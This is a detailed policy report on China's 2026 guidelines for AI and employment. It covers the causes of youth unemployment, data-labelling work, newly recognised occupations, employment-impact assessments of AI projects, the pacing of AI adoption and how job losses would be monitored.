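**Weak demand** is the most obvious alternative explanation. Many of the workers in the Global Neighbours article saw falling company revenue and the slowing economy as the main pressures, and AI as a way for employers to keep up output with fewer people. The two causes can work together, because a company might use AI to do more when sales are growing but to save on wages when they are falling. In spring 2026, a careers officer at a leading university in eastern China said that recruitment and average pay were both lower than in the previous two years, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026). Humanities students from less competitive universities had the hardest time.

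A slump makes AI's effects hard to identify because companies short of money also stop hiring before they start firing. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports an argument that some estimates of AI's harm to junior staff may reflect a general slowdown in hiring. Unemployment is high among young people and steady at 3.9 percent among those aged 30–59, a pattern that a hiring freeze would produce whether AI or the slump caused it.

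**The property slump** affects the kind of growth China has as well as the amount. Zhang Xiaochong (2026), in *10月失业率降到5.1%，就业大局稳住了*, cites economic models in which high-tech industry creates considerably fewer jobs per unit of output than property or services. Property also supports long chains of small firms. When growth moves from building flats to making advanced equipment, output can rise without much new hiring, even if the new factories use no AI.

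The effect of **trade** is harder to assess. Wu (2026), in *China’s youth unemployment rate edges down in May as economic strains persist*, linked young people's difficulties partly to wars and geopolitical conflict, and the human resources ministry's January plans came amid rising protectionism. But exports were growing strongly by the autumn, and Wang Qing, an analyst quoted by Zhang Xiaochong, expected growth to stay above 20 percent until the end of the year. Trade disputes may have damaged particular industries and made employers nervous, but a general collapse in exports cannot explain the October figures.

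In its employment-first plan, the State Council named the **widening gap between workers' skills and employers' needs** as the main problem in the job market, according to Caixin Global. Universities are slow to adjust, partly because a degree takes about four years. The ShanghaiTech researchers found that more than half of the undergraduates admitted in 2025 were entering subjects that lead mainly to work highly exposed to AI. Admission scores for these subjects, a rough sign of their popularity with applicants, had not fallen relative to those for other subjects.

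AI can make this mismatch worse by changing what employers want while students are still on their courses, so the two explanations overlap. However, Zhang and Li (2025), in *How is AI reshaping the employment market?*, found that the mismatch between education and jobs was worsening across the market but easing in occupations highly exposed to AI. This could be because AI helps people into suitable work, or because employers who hire fewer people can be choosier.

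### How much of this is AI?

The timing rules out AI as the original cause of high youth unemployment. The rate reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT and before many Chinese companies could have reorganised their work around such tools. That figure was calculated with an older method and cannot be compared with today's, but it still shows a severe problem, which AI can at most have prolonged or worsened.

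The differences between occupations are the best evidence that AI has done some harm. Among non-routine office jobs, He and Li found that demand fell by about 25 percent per point of exposure where the work was mainly analysing information, and hardly changed where it was mainly dealing with people or making complex decisions. Neither the end of zero-Covid nor the property slump explains that difference very well, because there is no obvious reason for a general slump to affect only the first kind of work. But the second group contained only 625 advertisements, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of more than 20 percent there too.

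No Chinese study described here estimates how much of the 17.2 percent youth unemployment rate is due to AI. Job advertisements cannot provide that estimate because they record what employers say they want, not whom they hire, and the researchers cannot link them to the young people in the unemployment survey. The published unemployment rates by age group do not show which occupations the unemployed are trying to enter. Li and Wang also stress the need for better measures of whether companies have adopted AI, since a firm that has automated its accounts department gets the same exposure score as one that has never tried to.

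Researchers could better measure AI's effect on hiring if they linked payroll or social insurance records to the date when each employer began using AI. They could then see whether hiring fell after adoption, and whether it fell further than at similar companies that were also short of orders. The government's planned survey of AI and jobs could also help if it includes a question about posts that employers decided not to fill.

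## How are the guidelines meant to create jobs, occupations and businesses?

Most of the measures in tasks 1 to 5 lower the cost of doing business with AI, for example through loans, cheap tools and support for start-ups. They create jobs only if companies then need more people.

Data labelling, the job the General Office picked out for central and western China, is a good test of this approach. It employs well over 100,000 people, often on low pay, and AI already does much of the work in the best-established fields.

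### Core industries in the east, labelling and devices inland

Under task 1, the eastern provinces are to develop "core" AI industries, while central and western regions take on related work, such as data labelling and making smart devices. Data labelling, or annotation, means marking up raw data so that an AI model can learn from it, for example by drawing a box around each pedestrian in a scan of a road.

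Companies have their own reasons to move data labelling inland. Guizhou, a relatively poor south-western province, had more than 10,000 annotators by December 2025, according to 环球网, a state-run news site. One Shanghai labelling company opened a branch in the provincial capital in July 2025, had a team of 300 there about six months later, and planned to expand it to more than 1,000 in 2026. The branch's manager cited plentiful labour at moderate cost and the province's 53,000 graduates a year in subjects related to big data.

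The AI Plus targets should help device factories somewhat, because wider adoption means more phones, cars and appliances to build. Labelling jobs are less secure, because a company that went to Guizhou for affordable staff has little reason to stay if software can do the work.

### Loans, cheap tools and start-up money

Companies that may qualify for task 1's special loans include "AI-native" companies (those built around AI from the start) and the specialised small firms that the government promotes as "little giants", according to the Chinese text in iFeng. The text gives no interest rate or loan size. Such a loan can save jobs when a sound company runs short of cash, perhaps because a large customer pays late. It does much less for a company that has lost its customers, and officials cannot easily tell whether a borrower would have kept its staff without the loan.

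A separate scheme, set out in the Ministry of Finance's *关于实施中小微企业贷款贴息政策的通知* (2026), gives an idea of the sums involved. The central government pays 1.5 percentage points of the annual interest on up to 50 million yuan of loans per small or medium-sized private company, for up to two years. On a loan of 10 million yuan, that saves 150,000 yuan a year, enough to pay about two and a half workers 5,000 yuan a month. But the subsidy is mainly for loans to buy fixed assets, such as machinery, and AI is among the eligible fields. Because it makes equipment cheaper relative to workers, some companies may use it to automate.

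Task 2 is meant to bring AI into small firms. Officials are to encourage digital products that are "small, fast, light and precise", which roughly means cheap tools that solve one problem without rebuilding the company's computer systems. They are also to guarantee small firms and the self-employed equal use of data and algorithms "in accordance with law". Access to data matters because a small shop can buy the same forecasting software as a large online retailer but has far fewer sales records to put into it. However, the task does not specify what data larger companies should share, or at what price.

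A small firm with better tools may win more orders and hire, but it may also no longer need an assistant for accounts and advertising. PwC reports that the companies with the largest productivity gains also raised pay and took on staff, but this does not establish that AI was the cause. Growing companies have more money to spend on AI, and some of their new jobs may be offset by job losses at competitors.

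Under Task 3, the state's venture-capital and AI-industry funds are to support AI companies "in a market-oriented way". Fund managers will presumably choose the companies they expect to be profitable, whether or not those companies employ many people. Officials are also to build open-source communities, where programmers publish code that others can reuse, so that founders have less to develop from scratch. Local governments are to offer incubation services and promote start-ups based on research results, industrial development, vocational skills or everyday needs.

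AI can also reduce the number of jobs that each start-up brings. China Daily's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026) describes Lu Guozong, who makes high-definition video alone at a computer in a Shanghai studio, with no camera or lighting crew. If his films would otherwise have been too expensive to make, he has gained work and nobody has lost any. But if a client would have hired a crew, several people have lost work, and a count of new businesses would not show this.

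Jobs at young companies can also disappear quickly. Jiaohuidian News's *AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* (2026) describes a labelling company in Xuzhou, a city in Jiangsu province, that opened in 2025. At its peak it had more than 100 staff and monthly revenue above 1 million yuan. By September 2026 it had just over 20 full-time staff, and its monthly revenue was little more than a tenth of its peak.

One company is too little evidence to estimate survival rates, but the case shows why the number of jobs at launch is a poor measure of success. Tasks 1 to 5 do not require supported start-ups to employ anyone after a year or two. To learn whether the support produces lasting jobs, officials would have to follow supported companies for several years and compare them with similar ones that received no support.

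### How an occupation becomes official

Task 4 calls for more AI occupations. Companies, industry associations and similar bodies usually propose additions to China's national classification of occupations. Experts review the proposals, and the human resources ministry publishes those it favours for public comment. In May 2025 the ministry consulted on 42 additions, including "generative AI system tester" and "generative AI animation producer", according to Geopolitechs.

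To be recognised, an occupation must already have a workforce of some size and good prospects, according to state broadcaster 央视新闻's *11个新职业、23个新工种，正式发布！* (2026). The ministry then draws up a national standard that sets out the duties and the skills expected at each level. Approved organisations can test workers against it and issue certificates. The standards do not always keep up with new occupations, and experts quoted in Economic Information Daily's *新职业“上新”折射产业发展新风向* (2026) want skill standards and rules for training and assessment to come out alongside them.

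The main benefit of recognition for a worker is a certificate that employers elsewhere can understand. Geopolitechs notes that recognition also lets local governments run certification and subsidy programmes for the occupation, so a worker may get help paying for AI training. Recognition does not come with a job, a contract or a minimum wage.

The ministry recognised 72 new occupations in 2021–2025, of which more than 20 relate to AI, according to China Daily. An eighth batch followed in September 2026, with 11 occupations and 23 "job types" (narrower specialities within an occupation). Some, such as technicians for AI-controlled robots and developers of AI agents, are products of recent technology, while others, such as community workers, have existed for a long time. An occupation must already have a workforce to qualify, so recognition partly records jobs that people already do.

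This casts doubt on an estimate, which China Daily attributes to unnamed experts, that each new occupation can drive employment for 300,000 to 500,000 people in the short term. For 72 occupations, that would be 21.6 million to 36 million people. Qiu Chaoyi (2026), a People's Daily reporter, writes in the commentary *人工智能越来越强，咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗？* that over 12 million new urban jobs were created each year in the same period, or a little over 60 million in total. The new occupations would have to account for roughly a third to three-fifths of them. That is hard to believe unless the estimate includes many people who were already doing the work.

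### The AI trainer

The ministry recognised AI trainer (人工智能训练师) as an occupation in 2020. Its official duties include labelling data, improving algorithms and maintaining AI systems. Shanghai classes it as a highly skilled job with a critical shortage of workers. In 2025, 16,300 people there took part in AI trainer assessments and nearly 11,000 received certificates, according to China Daily. One manager in the city said demand was growing by more than 30 percent a year.

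In Xuzhou, Zhang Zhishuo also prefers to call himself an AI trainer. He draws three-dimensional boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in laser scans of roads, and earns between a few hundredths of a yuan and a little over 0.1 yuan (about 1.4 US cents) for each box. Basic annotators earn 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month (roughly 420 to 560 US dollars), according to Jiaohuidian. At 0.1 yuan a box, someone would have to draw about 200 boxes an hour for 22 eight-hour days, or 35,000 boxes in total, to earn 3,500 yuan.

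Specialists can earn far more. Pay in the industry ranges from 2,000 to 50,000 yuan a month, and the manager of a Nanjing company said the highest-paid work starts at doctorate level. He had seen a project on engineering drawings that paid 100 yuan per item. An average wage for AI trainers would therefore be a poor guide to what a newcomer could earn. Many office workers would take a pay cut if they moved into basic labelling, since the advertised jobs that the ShanghaiTech researchers found were hardest hit paid 5,000 to 8,000 yuan.

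There seems to be no reliable national count of AI trainers, but the government's first seven pilot cities employed about 140,000 people in data labelling in mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). Jiangsu had nearly 19,000, at 132 companies. These totals do not separate full-time staff from students and parents who label data at home for extra income. Even if all 140,000 jobs were full-time, there would be only about one for every 100 students expected to graduate in 2026.

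The government wants the data-labelling industry to spread. Gao Kang (2026) reported in *我国将在32个城市部署第二批数据标注先行先试工作* that another 32 cities would join the pilots, bringing the total to 39.

### Is AI taking over the labelling?

AI already does much of the simpler work in data labelling. An image that once took an annotator five minutes now takes one minute, because software draws the boxes and a person corrects them. Sun Chao, who runs a data company in Xuzhou, told Jiaohuidian that automatic labelling can replace about 85 percent of the human work in mature, standardised fields such as driving and factory inspection. He put net profit margins for routine labelling at 3 to 5 percent, which leaves companies little money to keep staff they no longer need.

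Poorer regions have tried data labelling as a source of jobs before. From around 2019, technology companies, charities and local governments set up labelling centres in counties in Shaanxi, Gansu, Guizhou and other inland provinces. Initium Media's *教會機器認識蘋果之後，縣城「寶媽」被 AI 拋棄* (2026) reports that 17 centres had employed about 5,800 people in total by the end of 2023, nearly 70 percent of them women. Many were mothers whose family duties kept them in the area. The centres offered them a rare chance of office work with free weekends, though at piece rates. Initium reports that demand has since moved away from these places as AI has improved. Task 1 now directs similar work to the same regions.

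The National Data Administration, which runs the pilots, is meanwhile promoting better labelling technology. On 27 October, four days after the guidelines came out, it met officials from the 39 cities and listed networks of expert annotators and a special project on labelling technology among its main tools, according to 钛媒体. This makes sense as AI policy, because developers need good data at a reasonable price. But better tools will probably reduce the hours of work each dataset requires, and expert networks will not help people whose only qualification is being able to use a mouse.

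Wang Jin, a dean at Nantong University, expects demand for skilled annotators to grow. Automatic labelling still makes many mistakes in ambiguous cases, ethical judgements and specialist fields, and robots need much more data. He cited estimates that a capable robot "brain" requires tens of millions of hours of good interaction data, but that only a few hundred thousand hours from real robots exist worldwide.

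Collecting data for robots creates jobs, although so far many resemble basic labelling. Bai Zhou (2026), in *我在深圳，给机器人当“老师”，月入八千*, described young people in Shenzhen who wear camera helmets weighing several pounds and repeat simple movements for robots to learn. One new graduate spent her days moving goods from a supermarket shelf to a basket, hundreds of times. Monthly pay had fallen from 8,000–10,000 yuan to 6,000–7,000 as the work became standardised, and there was no route to promotion. Some companies now pay mothers by the piece to record their housework.

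### When does cheaper production add jobs?

If AI lets each worker produce more, a company needs fewer people for the same output. It needs more people only if sales grow faster than output per worker.

Suppose 100 people make 1,000 advertising videos a month and sell them for 1,000 yuan each. AI then lets each person make 20 videos a month instead of 10, and competition halves the price. The effect on jobs depends on how many more videos customers buy.

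| Videos sold per month | Price (yuan) | Customers' total spending (yuan) | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (before AI) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 750,000 | 75 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 1,250,000 | 125 |

When the price falls as fast as the labour needed for each video, employment rises only if customers spend more in total than before. Economists call such demand elastic, and it is more likely where the old price kept many buyers away, such as small shops that could not afford a video. If the company keeps its price at 1,000 yuan and takes the savings as profit, it still sells 1,000 videos and needs only 50 people.

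The volume of images has to grow fivefold to keep the same number of people busy on the labelling job that fell from five minutes to one. That may be possible, since the total size of China's high-quality datasets grew by more than 60 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua, and a year at that pace would multiply it by more than six. But Xinhua's figure measures storage, and video takes up a lot of storage without necessarily requiring more labelling. The Xuzhou company lost most of its orders while the datasets were growing this quickly.

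Live-stream selling has been a large source of new jobs in recent years, and its sales passed 5 trillion yuan in 2025, according to 新周刊's *曾经日入过万的网红职业，被月薪800的AI悄悄顶替* (2026). Yet average monthly pay for mid-ranking hosts in Hangzhou, the centre of the trade, has fallen below 20,000 yuan, and nearly half of all hosts leave within a year. An AI-generated host costs a tenth as much as a human one, according to figures from JD.com. The magazine doubts that AI hosts alone explain the decline, since the business was already moving away from a few star sellers. But where an AI host replaces a person completely, extra broadcasts create no work for human hosts, so any new jobs have to come from elsewhere in the business, such as packing and delivery.

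### Gross and net job creation

Gross job creation counts every new job, while net job creation subtracts the jobs that disappear. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, which Geopolitechs cites through a Chinese researcher's article, forecasts 170 million new jobs worldwide by 2030 and up to 92 million displaced, a net gain of at least 78 million. The forecast covers wider economic changes as well as technology, so these numbers don't measure the effect of AI alone.

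The numbers of new occupations, certificates and labelling staff are gross figures, which do not subtract lost jobs. China's best-known employment figure, the 12.67 million new urban jobs of 2025, is also largely gross. Officials deduct people who retire or die, but not people who are laid off, so a translator who loses a job to AI and then finds one as a courier can add to the year's total. The figure could therefore stay above 12 million even if AI removed as many jobs as it created.

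A full account of AI's net effect on jobs would also subtract the openings lost to hiring freezes. Even a net gain may not help an individual much if the new job is in another province or requires a computing degree.

### Services, older industries and the case for optimism

Task 5 covers the sectors where most people already work. In factories and on farms, officials are to promote ways for people and machines to work together, much as JD.com did with some of its customer service staff. They are also to encourage more specialised business services, better and more varied consumer services, and new kinds of leisure spending.

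There is a sound economic argument for looking to services for new jobs. As technology makes goods and routine office work cheaper, people can spend more of their income on things that still take human time, such as care, repairs and travel, and jobs move towards those activities. This is a form of the Baumol effect, which Li and Wang list among the main ways AI affects how income is divided between workers and owners of capital. Cai Fang, a prominent labour economist, also sees services as a source of work.

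Demand for some of these services is growing. Retail spending on services rose by an average of 10.4 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, according to Qiu's *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (2026). 央视新闻's *这批新职业，非常缺人！* (2026) reported that China has more than 323 million people aged 60 or over, many of whom may need handrails or a safer bathroom. The country also has nearly 44 million electric and other new-energy vehicles but fewer than 100,000 experienced, certified technicians. Much of this is physical work in homes or garages, which a language model cannot do.

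Officials and state media also cite history. In his January commentary, Qiu pointed out that steam engines and assembly lines destroyed some jobs but led to new investment and demand, and eventually to many more jobs. According to Geopolitechs, experts linked to the human resources ministry think new AI jobs could match or exceed those lost. They see timing as the main difficulty, because old jobs usually disappear before new ones appear. They hope AI will shorten this gap by helping new industries grow faster.

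History gives good reason to doubt forecasts of permanent mass unemployment, but it is less reassuring about the next ten years. In Beijing Daily's *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026), Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, argues that the internet was valuable mainly for connecting people, whereas AI's distinctive ability is to replace labour. He is still fairly optimistic, because he expects tourism and modern services to absorb many workers and thinks the state can moderate the pace of change.

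Claims of a shortage of AI talent are weaker evidence, because unfilled engineering jobs do not help a dismissed clerk who cannot do the work. Qiu cites market data showing 3.5 openings for every qualified AI technician, while the article that Geopolitechs translated gives a ratio of ten to one and a shortage of more than five million people. The two ratios presumably measure different things.

That clerk could more realistically move into service work, but service jobs depend on household spending. People who lose their jobs, or fear that they will, tend to put off holidays and home improvements. If AI reduces wages and hiring before the new service jobs appear, it will also reduce the spending that is supposed to pay for them.

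## How does the state plan to assess AI projects and pace AI adoption?

Services may eventually provide enough new work, but that will take years, and a company can hand much of a call centre's work to AI within months. In task 7, the General Office told officials to estimate how some AI projects would affect jobs before the projects go ahead. In task 6, it told them to be careful about how quickly AI spreads through industries that employ many people.

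### What task 7 requires

Officials must assess AI projects in market-access fields that may cause a fairly large shock to employment, but they have discretion in all other fields. The General Office set no threshold, method or penalty, and did not say that a bad result blocks a project.

Two terms in the Chinese text carried by iFeng narrow the rule further. The first is "application-scenario project" (应用场景项目). In Chinese AI policy, a scenario is a particular setting where AI is used, such as sorting parcels or answering customers. Officials are therefore to assess planned uses of AI, which excludes the mere release of a new language model.

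The second term is *pingshen* (评审), translated here as "review". It usually means an appraisal, often by a panel of experts, whereas the ordinary word for official approval is *shenpi* (审批). Officials make the assessment alongside a review that is already taking place, so they have no occasion to assess a project that nobody reviews.

The rule is also slightly circular, because officials have to decide that a project may cause a fairly large shock before they do the assessment that would estimate the shock's size. China's environmental reviews avoid this problem with a catalogue that sorts projects by type and size. Employment-risk assessment will need something similar, or each reviewer will have to guess which projects to assess.

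### Which fields are "market-access fields"?

In Chinese regulation, "market access" normally refers to permission to enter a line of business. The government publishes a national negative list of activities that are closed to investors or require a permit, and companies may enter any activity not on it. Banking, insurance, hospitals and ride-hailing all require permits. The most natural reading of task 7 is that market-access fields are the activities on this list that require a permit. But the meaning is unsettled, because the General Office did not mention the list in the guidelines, and the Beijing News noted five days after publication that the text specified no industries.

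On a narrow reading, only an application for a permit triggers the assessment. A company that wants to run driverless taxis would need an assessment before any driver lost work. A bank that replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot would not, because it already has its licence and is not applying to enter a new business.

On a broader reading, the field itself counts, so officials would assess any large AI project in banking that comes up for review for any reason, such as the bank's application for public money. The word "fields" (领域) fits this reading a little better, but detailed rules will have to settle the question.

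Neither reading covers translation agencies or design studios, which need no special permit to operate. Translation is among the occupations most exposed to AI, so the part of task 7 that applies to firms may leave out some of the work where people are most likely to be displaced.

### Tiantai county's assessments

The nearest working precedent comes from Tiantai, a county in the eastern province of Zhejiang. Its scheme predates the guidelines and covers major projects in general, whether or not they use AI. As the Beijing News describes it, an assessment has up to three steps:

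1. The organisation building the project submits a self-assessment.
2. The county's human resources officials make an assessment of their own.
3. Where necessary, they invite experts and other departments to examine the case as a third party.

The officials consider how many jobs there will be, how stable and well paid they will be, and how well workers will be protected. By the end of November 2025 they had assessed 13 major projects.

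One was a project to improve the county's capabilities in the internet of things (networks of connected devices). The assessors found that local people lacked the skills for its AI data-modelling work, so the project would have to rely on specialists from elsewhere. The human resources officials then began working with other departments on ways to train people.

After the assessment, the county suspended another project, an operating platform for a virtual power plant. The platform is software that coordinates many small generators, batteries and electricity users as if they were a single power station. The reasons given were that registering the company locally was difficult and that the project would do too little for employment; they did not include displacement by AI.

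The case shows that an employment assessment can delay a project in practice, even though task 7 doesn't provide for this. Tiantai wanted a locally registered company that would employ people in Tiantai, and other counties are likely to look for the same. By that standard, a chatbot developer that brought 50 jobs to the county would do well even if its customers elsewhere dismissed 500 people. To detect such displacement, assessors would have to count jobs outside the county, which a county government has little reason to do.

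The provinces may write better rules. In Zhejiang Daily's *让普通劳动者多一份笃定*, Jiang Xinru (2026) reported on 27 November that Zhejiang was assessing how major projects affect employment and drafting its own opinions to carry out the October guidelines. A supervision group from the provincial legislature wanted these assessments to focus more on AI and recommended clear "boundaries" on replacing people with technology. Such boundaries would go further than task 7, in which the General Office reserved no work for humans, but they are so far only a recommendation.

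The provincial government of neighbouring Jiangsu (2026) instead made employment-impact assessment part of its social-stability risk assessments, in an employment plan for 2026–2030 signed on 22 November. Chinese officials already use these risk assessments to judge whether a decision could set off protests or disputes, and they can delay or drop a plan that looks too risky. A project that threatened mass layoffs could therefore be delayed or dropped in Jiangsu. But the risk assessments are designed to detect anger, so they may miss a company that quietly stops recruiting.

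In June 2026, the city of Changzhou, in Jiangsu, was already exploring a system for assessing effects on employment, according to The Paper, a Shanghai news site. The city's human resources bureau said so in a reply to a political adviser who had raised the effect of AI on vulnerable groups.

### Counting jobs in a hypothetical project

The Beijing News suggests asking whether an AI project that adds technical posts also removes operating posts, whether the new posts are in the same place as people who can fill them, and who will support workers in the meantime if jobs are lost before new ones are created.

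Suppose an insurance company employs 500 customer-service staff in an inland city. It plans an AI system that will eliminate 300 of their jobs over 18 months and create 90 new ones.

| Change in posts | Number | When | Where | Posts that present staff could fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service posts removed | −300 | Months 1 to 18 | Inland city | – |
| AI engineers | +20 | Before launch | Shanghai | 0 |
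| Chatbot trainers and checkers | +40 | Month 6 | Inland city | 25 |
| Specialists in difficult complaints | +30 | Month 12 | Inland city | 25 |

The company could truthfully announce 90 new jobs despite a net loss of 210. The inland city's net loss is 230 because the engineers will work in Shanghai.

These figures don't show how many people will have to find another employer. If eight staff resign or retire each month, 144 will go within 18 months anyway, and the company can leave their posts empty. Another 156 people will lose their posts. Of these, 50 can move into the new local posts, much as an experienced agent at JD.com moved to improving the company's chatbot, and the other 106 will need work elsewhere.

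Now suppose the company uses the same technology but removes the same 300 posts all at once in month 6. Only 48 people have left by then, and the complaints posts will not open for another six months. After 25 people move into training the chatbot, the company has to lay off the other 227, more than twice as many as in the first version.

The slower version prevents 121 dismissals but cuts just as many posts. During the 18 months, the company leaves 144 vacancies unfilled instead of 48, so more of the loss falls on people who would have applied for those jobs. Pacing can therefore protect existing staff while leaving fewer openings for young people looking for a first job.

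An official would have to decide which of these figures to use in judging whether the shock is "fairly large", as the guidelines put it. A company would prefer to count the 106 people who need other work rather than the 300 posts removed. Under the narrow reading of market-access fields, nobody would have to assess this project, because the insurer already has its licence.

### The pacing rule

Task 6 gives priority to using AI in dangerous and short-staffed jobs and calls for prudence in labour-intensive industries. This order makes economic sense because a robot that fills a post nobody wants displaces no one, and one that takes over dangerous work prevents injuries even if it displaces someone. Lou Lingtong, the head of a robotics company in Zhejiang, told the Beijing News that clothing factories, for example, constantly have to replace workers who retire or leave.

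But clothing manufacture is also labour-intensive, so both halves of the rule apply to it, as they do to shoemaking. Yuan Zhenshan (2026), in the Science and Technology Daily commentary *AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”*, describes shoe factories where machines are gradually taking over cutting, stitching and gluing. Many of the workers are older and have only one skill, which is a reason for caution, but glue fumes can be harmful, which is a reason to automate gluing early. Officials could reconcile the two by looking at each job separately, but task 6 does not explain how to weigh a shortage of workers against the risk of displacing those who remain.

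The General Office also did not specify how officials should slow AI adoption. Zhang Ying describes scope, intensity and pace as adjustable settings rather than orders. Officials probably have the most control where the state owns the company, pays a subsidy or chooses which demonstration projects to support. A private shoe factory that buys machines with its own money can set its own pace.

Yuan argues that the aim is to let workers respond earlier, not to slow technology down. Zhang Junbin (2026) used almost the same sentence on the same day in China Youth Daily's *“短暂的安静期”，政策应对最好的窗口期*, so this may be an official line. That description fits advance notice and retraining well, but it does not fit the instruction on labour-intensive industries, because being prudent about the pace of AI adoption must sometimes mean slowing it.

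The choice of industries is a more serious weakness. Yuan acknowledges that AI currently threatens routine office work more than manual work. He cites a Tsinghua University report that puts AI's "replacement rate" at 92 percent for legal clerical assistants and 87 percent for junior programmers. These rates presumably estimate how much of the work AI could do, since they are far too high to describe jobs already lost. Most officials would not consider a law firm or software company labour-intensive, so the caution in task 6 is likely to protect factory and warehouse workers better than entry-level office workers, whose openings have shrunk most.

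### Jiangsu's September 2026 measures

Jiangsu had already considered a much stricter way to limit automation. In September 2026, the general office of its provincial government issued 19 measures to stabilise, expand and improve employment. They cover employment-friendly cities, the supply of skilled workers, keeping and adding jobs, employment services, and help for particular groups.

Most of the measures are conventional employment policy, and many have numerical targets. Huang Hongfang (2026) listed the main ones in *江苏端出高质量就业“大礼包”*, an article for the provincial party newspaper.

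| Group or activity | Jiangsu's target for 2026–2030 |
|---|---|
| University graduates | 200,000 new policy-supported posts a year |
| Young entrepreneurs | Help 150,000 start a business |
| Subsidised training | 3 million places, of which 1 million in AI |
| People who struggle to find work | Help 500,000 into jobs, and create 5,000 public-welfare posts a year |

The province also promised an AI-assisted job-matching platform and employment services within 15 minutes of people's homes. It plans to extend injury insurance for platform workers and to guide companies to negotiate with couriers and ride-hailing drivers over algorithms and working rules.

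Jiangsu's measures on displacement by AI are more tentative. According to the Beijing News, the province listed a buffer period for workers facing unemployment and a reasonable minimum rate of human participation in labour-intensive industries as ideas to explore. It has not published a figure for the minimum rate or explained how it would measure it. Huang did not mention the minimum rate, which suggests that the province was not presenting it as central to the package. Jiangsu also ordered a special survey of AI's effects on employment, a month before the General Office asked for one nationally.

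The effect of such a minimum would depend largely on how it was measured. Suppose a shoe factory has 50 production steps, people do 40 of them, and the rule requires that people do at least 60 percent of the steps. The factory may automate ten more. If 120 of its 200 workers do those ten steps, it can dismiss all 120 and still comply.

A rule requiring people to work a minimum share of total human and machine hours could penalize companies for growing. A factory that kept all its staff but added a fully automated second line could fall below the minimum without displacing anyone.

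Jiangsu could avoid both faults by limiting how many jobs a factory may cut in a year, though that would in effect restrict dismissals. Any strict minimum would also give manufacturers a reason to build their next factory in a province without such a rule. The General Office left the idea out of the national guidelines, perhaps because it judged such a rule too rigid or wants to see what Jiangsu learns first.

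### Objections and replies

An assessment that starts from a company's own figures gives the company a reason to play down job losses. Zhang Ying thinks the risk of lawsuits strengthens that incentive, because an employer that openly attributes staff cuts to AI weakens its position if a dismissed worker sues. The employer is more likely to win if it describes the same cuts as a reorganisation or the result of poor performance.

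Tiantai's procedure partly addresses this objection, since officials make their own assessment and can call in outsiders. They could also check a company's forecast against its social insurance records a year or two later, which would show how many people it still employed. Expecting such a check, a company would have to forecast more carefully. But task 7 does not mention a follow-up, and without a penalty a false forecast would do the company little harm beyond damaging its reputation with local officials.

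Much AI adoption will never be reviewed. Zhang gives the example of work that once took ten people and now takes three with AI. The job still exists, but seven people are no longer needed, and the company may have done nothing more visible than subscribe to software. Statistics on adoption are also crude, recording only whether a business uses any AI at all. Yan Deli of the Tencent Research Institute, cited by China Youth Daily, collected official figures of this kind showing that about 10 percent of businesses in the United States and Canada use AI, and about 20 percent in the European Union and Britain.

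Officials can reply that project assessment is for large, sudden changes, and that the monitoring and surveys under tasks 16 and 17 are meant to pick up gradual ones. There is also a good case for being selective, because assessing every project would mean a lot of paperwork for few results. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed 8,000 companies in 14 countries this year. Of those that had adopted AI, 11 percent had cut jobs, and only 9 percent of that group, or about 1 percent of all adopters, had done so because of AI. However, that count can miss hiring freezes, which seem to cause most of the harm to employment in China, so the narrow assessment is justified only if the monitoring works.

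Some will object that delaying AI adoption lowers productivity. PwC reports that since 2022 productivity has grown much faster at the companies most exposed to AI than at the least exposed, and that the lead has widened to about threefold. Companies exposed to AI don't necessarily use it, and the two groups may differ in other ways, but if even part of the lead comes from AI, delay would mean giving up some productivity gains.

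The reply in China Youth Daily is that the gains usually arrive late. The American economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call this pattern a productivity J-curve. When companies adopt a major new technology, they first pay to reorganise and retrain, so productivity may stall or dip before it rises. Ekkehard Ernst, chief macroeconomist at the International Labour Organization, says that companies report large gains on single tasks, such as screening CVs, but that these do not add up to large gains across the business. People still have to check the AI's output, and many jobs consist largely of other tasks. A software engineer, for example, may spend only a third of the day writing code.

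The labour economist Cai Fang argues that companies can cut staff during the dip, before output improves. In an extreme case, lost jobs and stagnant incomes would weaken the wider economy and hold back productivity. If so, adopting AI more slowly at first in labour-intensive industries might protect workers with little loss of output in the short run.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because postponing the initial dip also postpones the gains that follow. Suppose an AI system costs a factory 2 million yuan in its first year, breaks even in the second and earns 3 million in each later year. After five years the factory is 7 million yuan ahead. If it starts a year late, it is only 4 million ahead by the same date, so the delay costs it 3 million, even though it looks like a saving of 2 million in the first year. The J-curve alone does not make delay free, though the cost could be smaller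 if AI becomes cheaper and better during the wait, as it has so far.

Training workers may make up for some of what is lost by delaying AI adoption. In the OECD's research, 89 percent of employees at companies that had trained their staff when introducing AI thought it had raised productivity, compared with 69 percent at companies that had not. These are employees' opinions, and well-run companies may be both more likely to train people and better at using AI. Even so, the figures suggest that a delay is more useful if companies spend it training workers.

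Pacing AI adoption is easiest to defend when a project's benefits are small and its harm to workers is large. Wei Qijia, a researcher at the State Information Center under the National Development and Reform Commission, made a similar point when he called for regulating unnecessary displacement that has no corresponding social benefit, according to Yicai Global. An official could apply that test to the imaginary insurer by asking whether customers get faster and better answers or the company merely saves wages while they wait longer. But this would require data on service quality as well as jobs, and task 7 covers only employment.

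## How will the government detect and respond to job losses from AI?

Most companies that adopt AI will never submit a project for review, so officials will learn of many job losses only after they have happened. Tasks 16 to 18 of the guidelines deal with these losses. China already had a warning and response system for mass unemployment, and the General Office has now extended it to cover AI. The system suits factory closures that put hundreds of people out of work at once, but is less suited to AI, which so far seems to reduce employment mainly by leading companies to advertise fewer jobs.

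### From shared data to a response plan

Under task 16, government departments are to share data on AI-related industries and employment, and jointly build models that monitor employment by region and industry. For example, the tax authorities could supply payroll records, and the human resources ministry data on vacancies and benefit claims. A model might then flag a city where customer-service employment is falling much faster than elsewhere.

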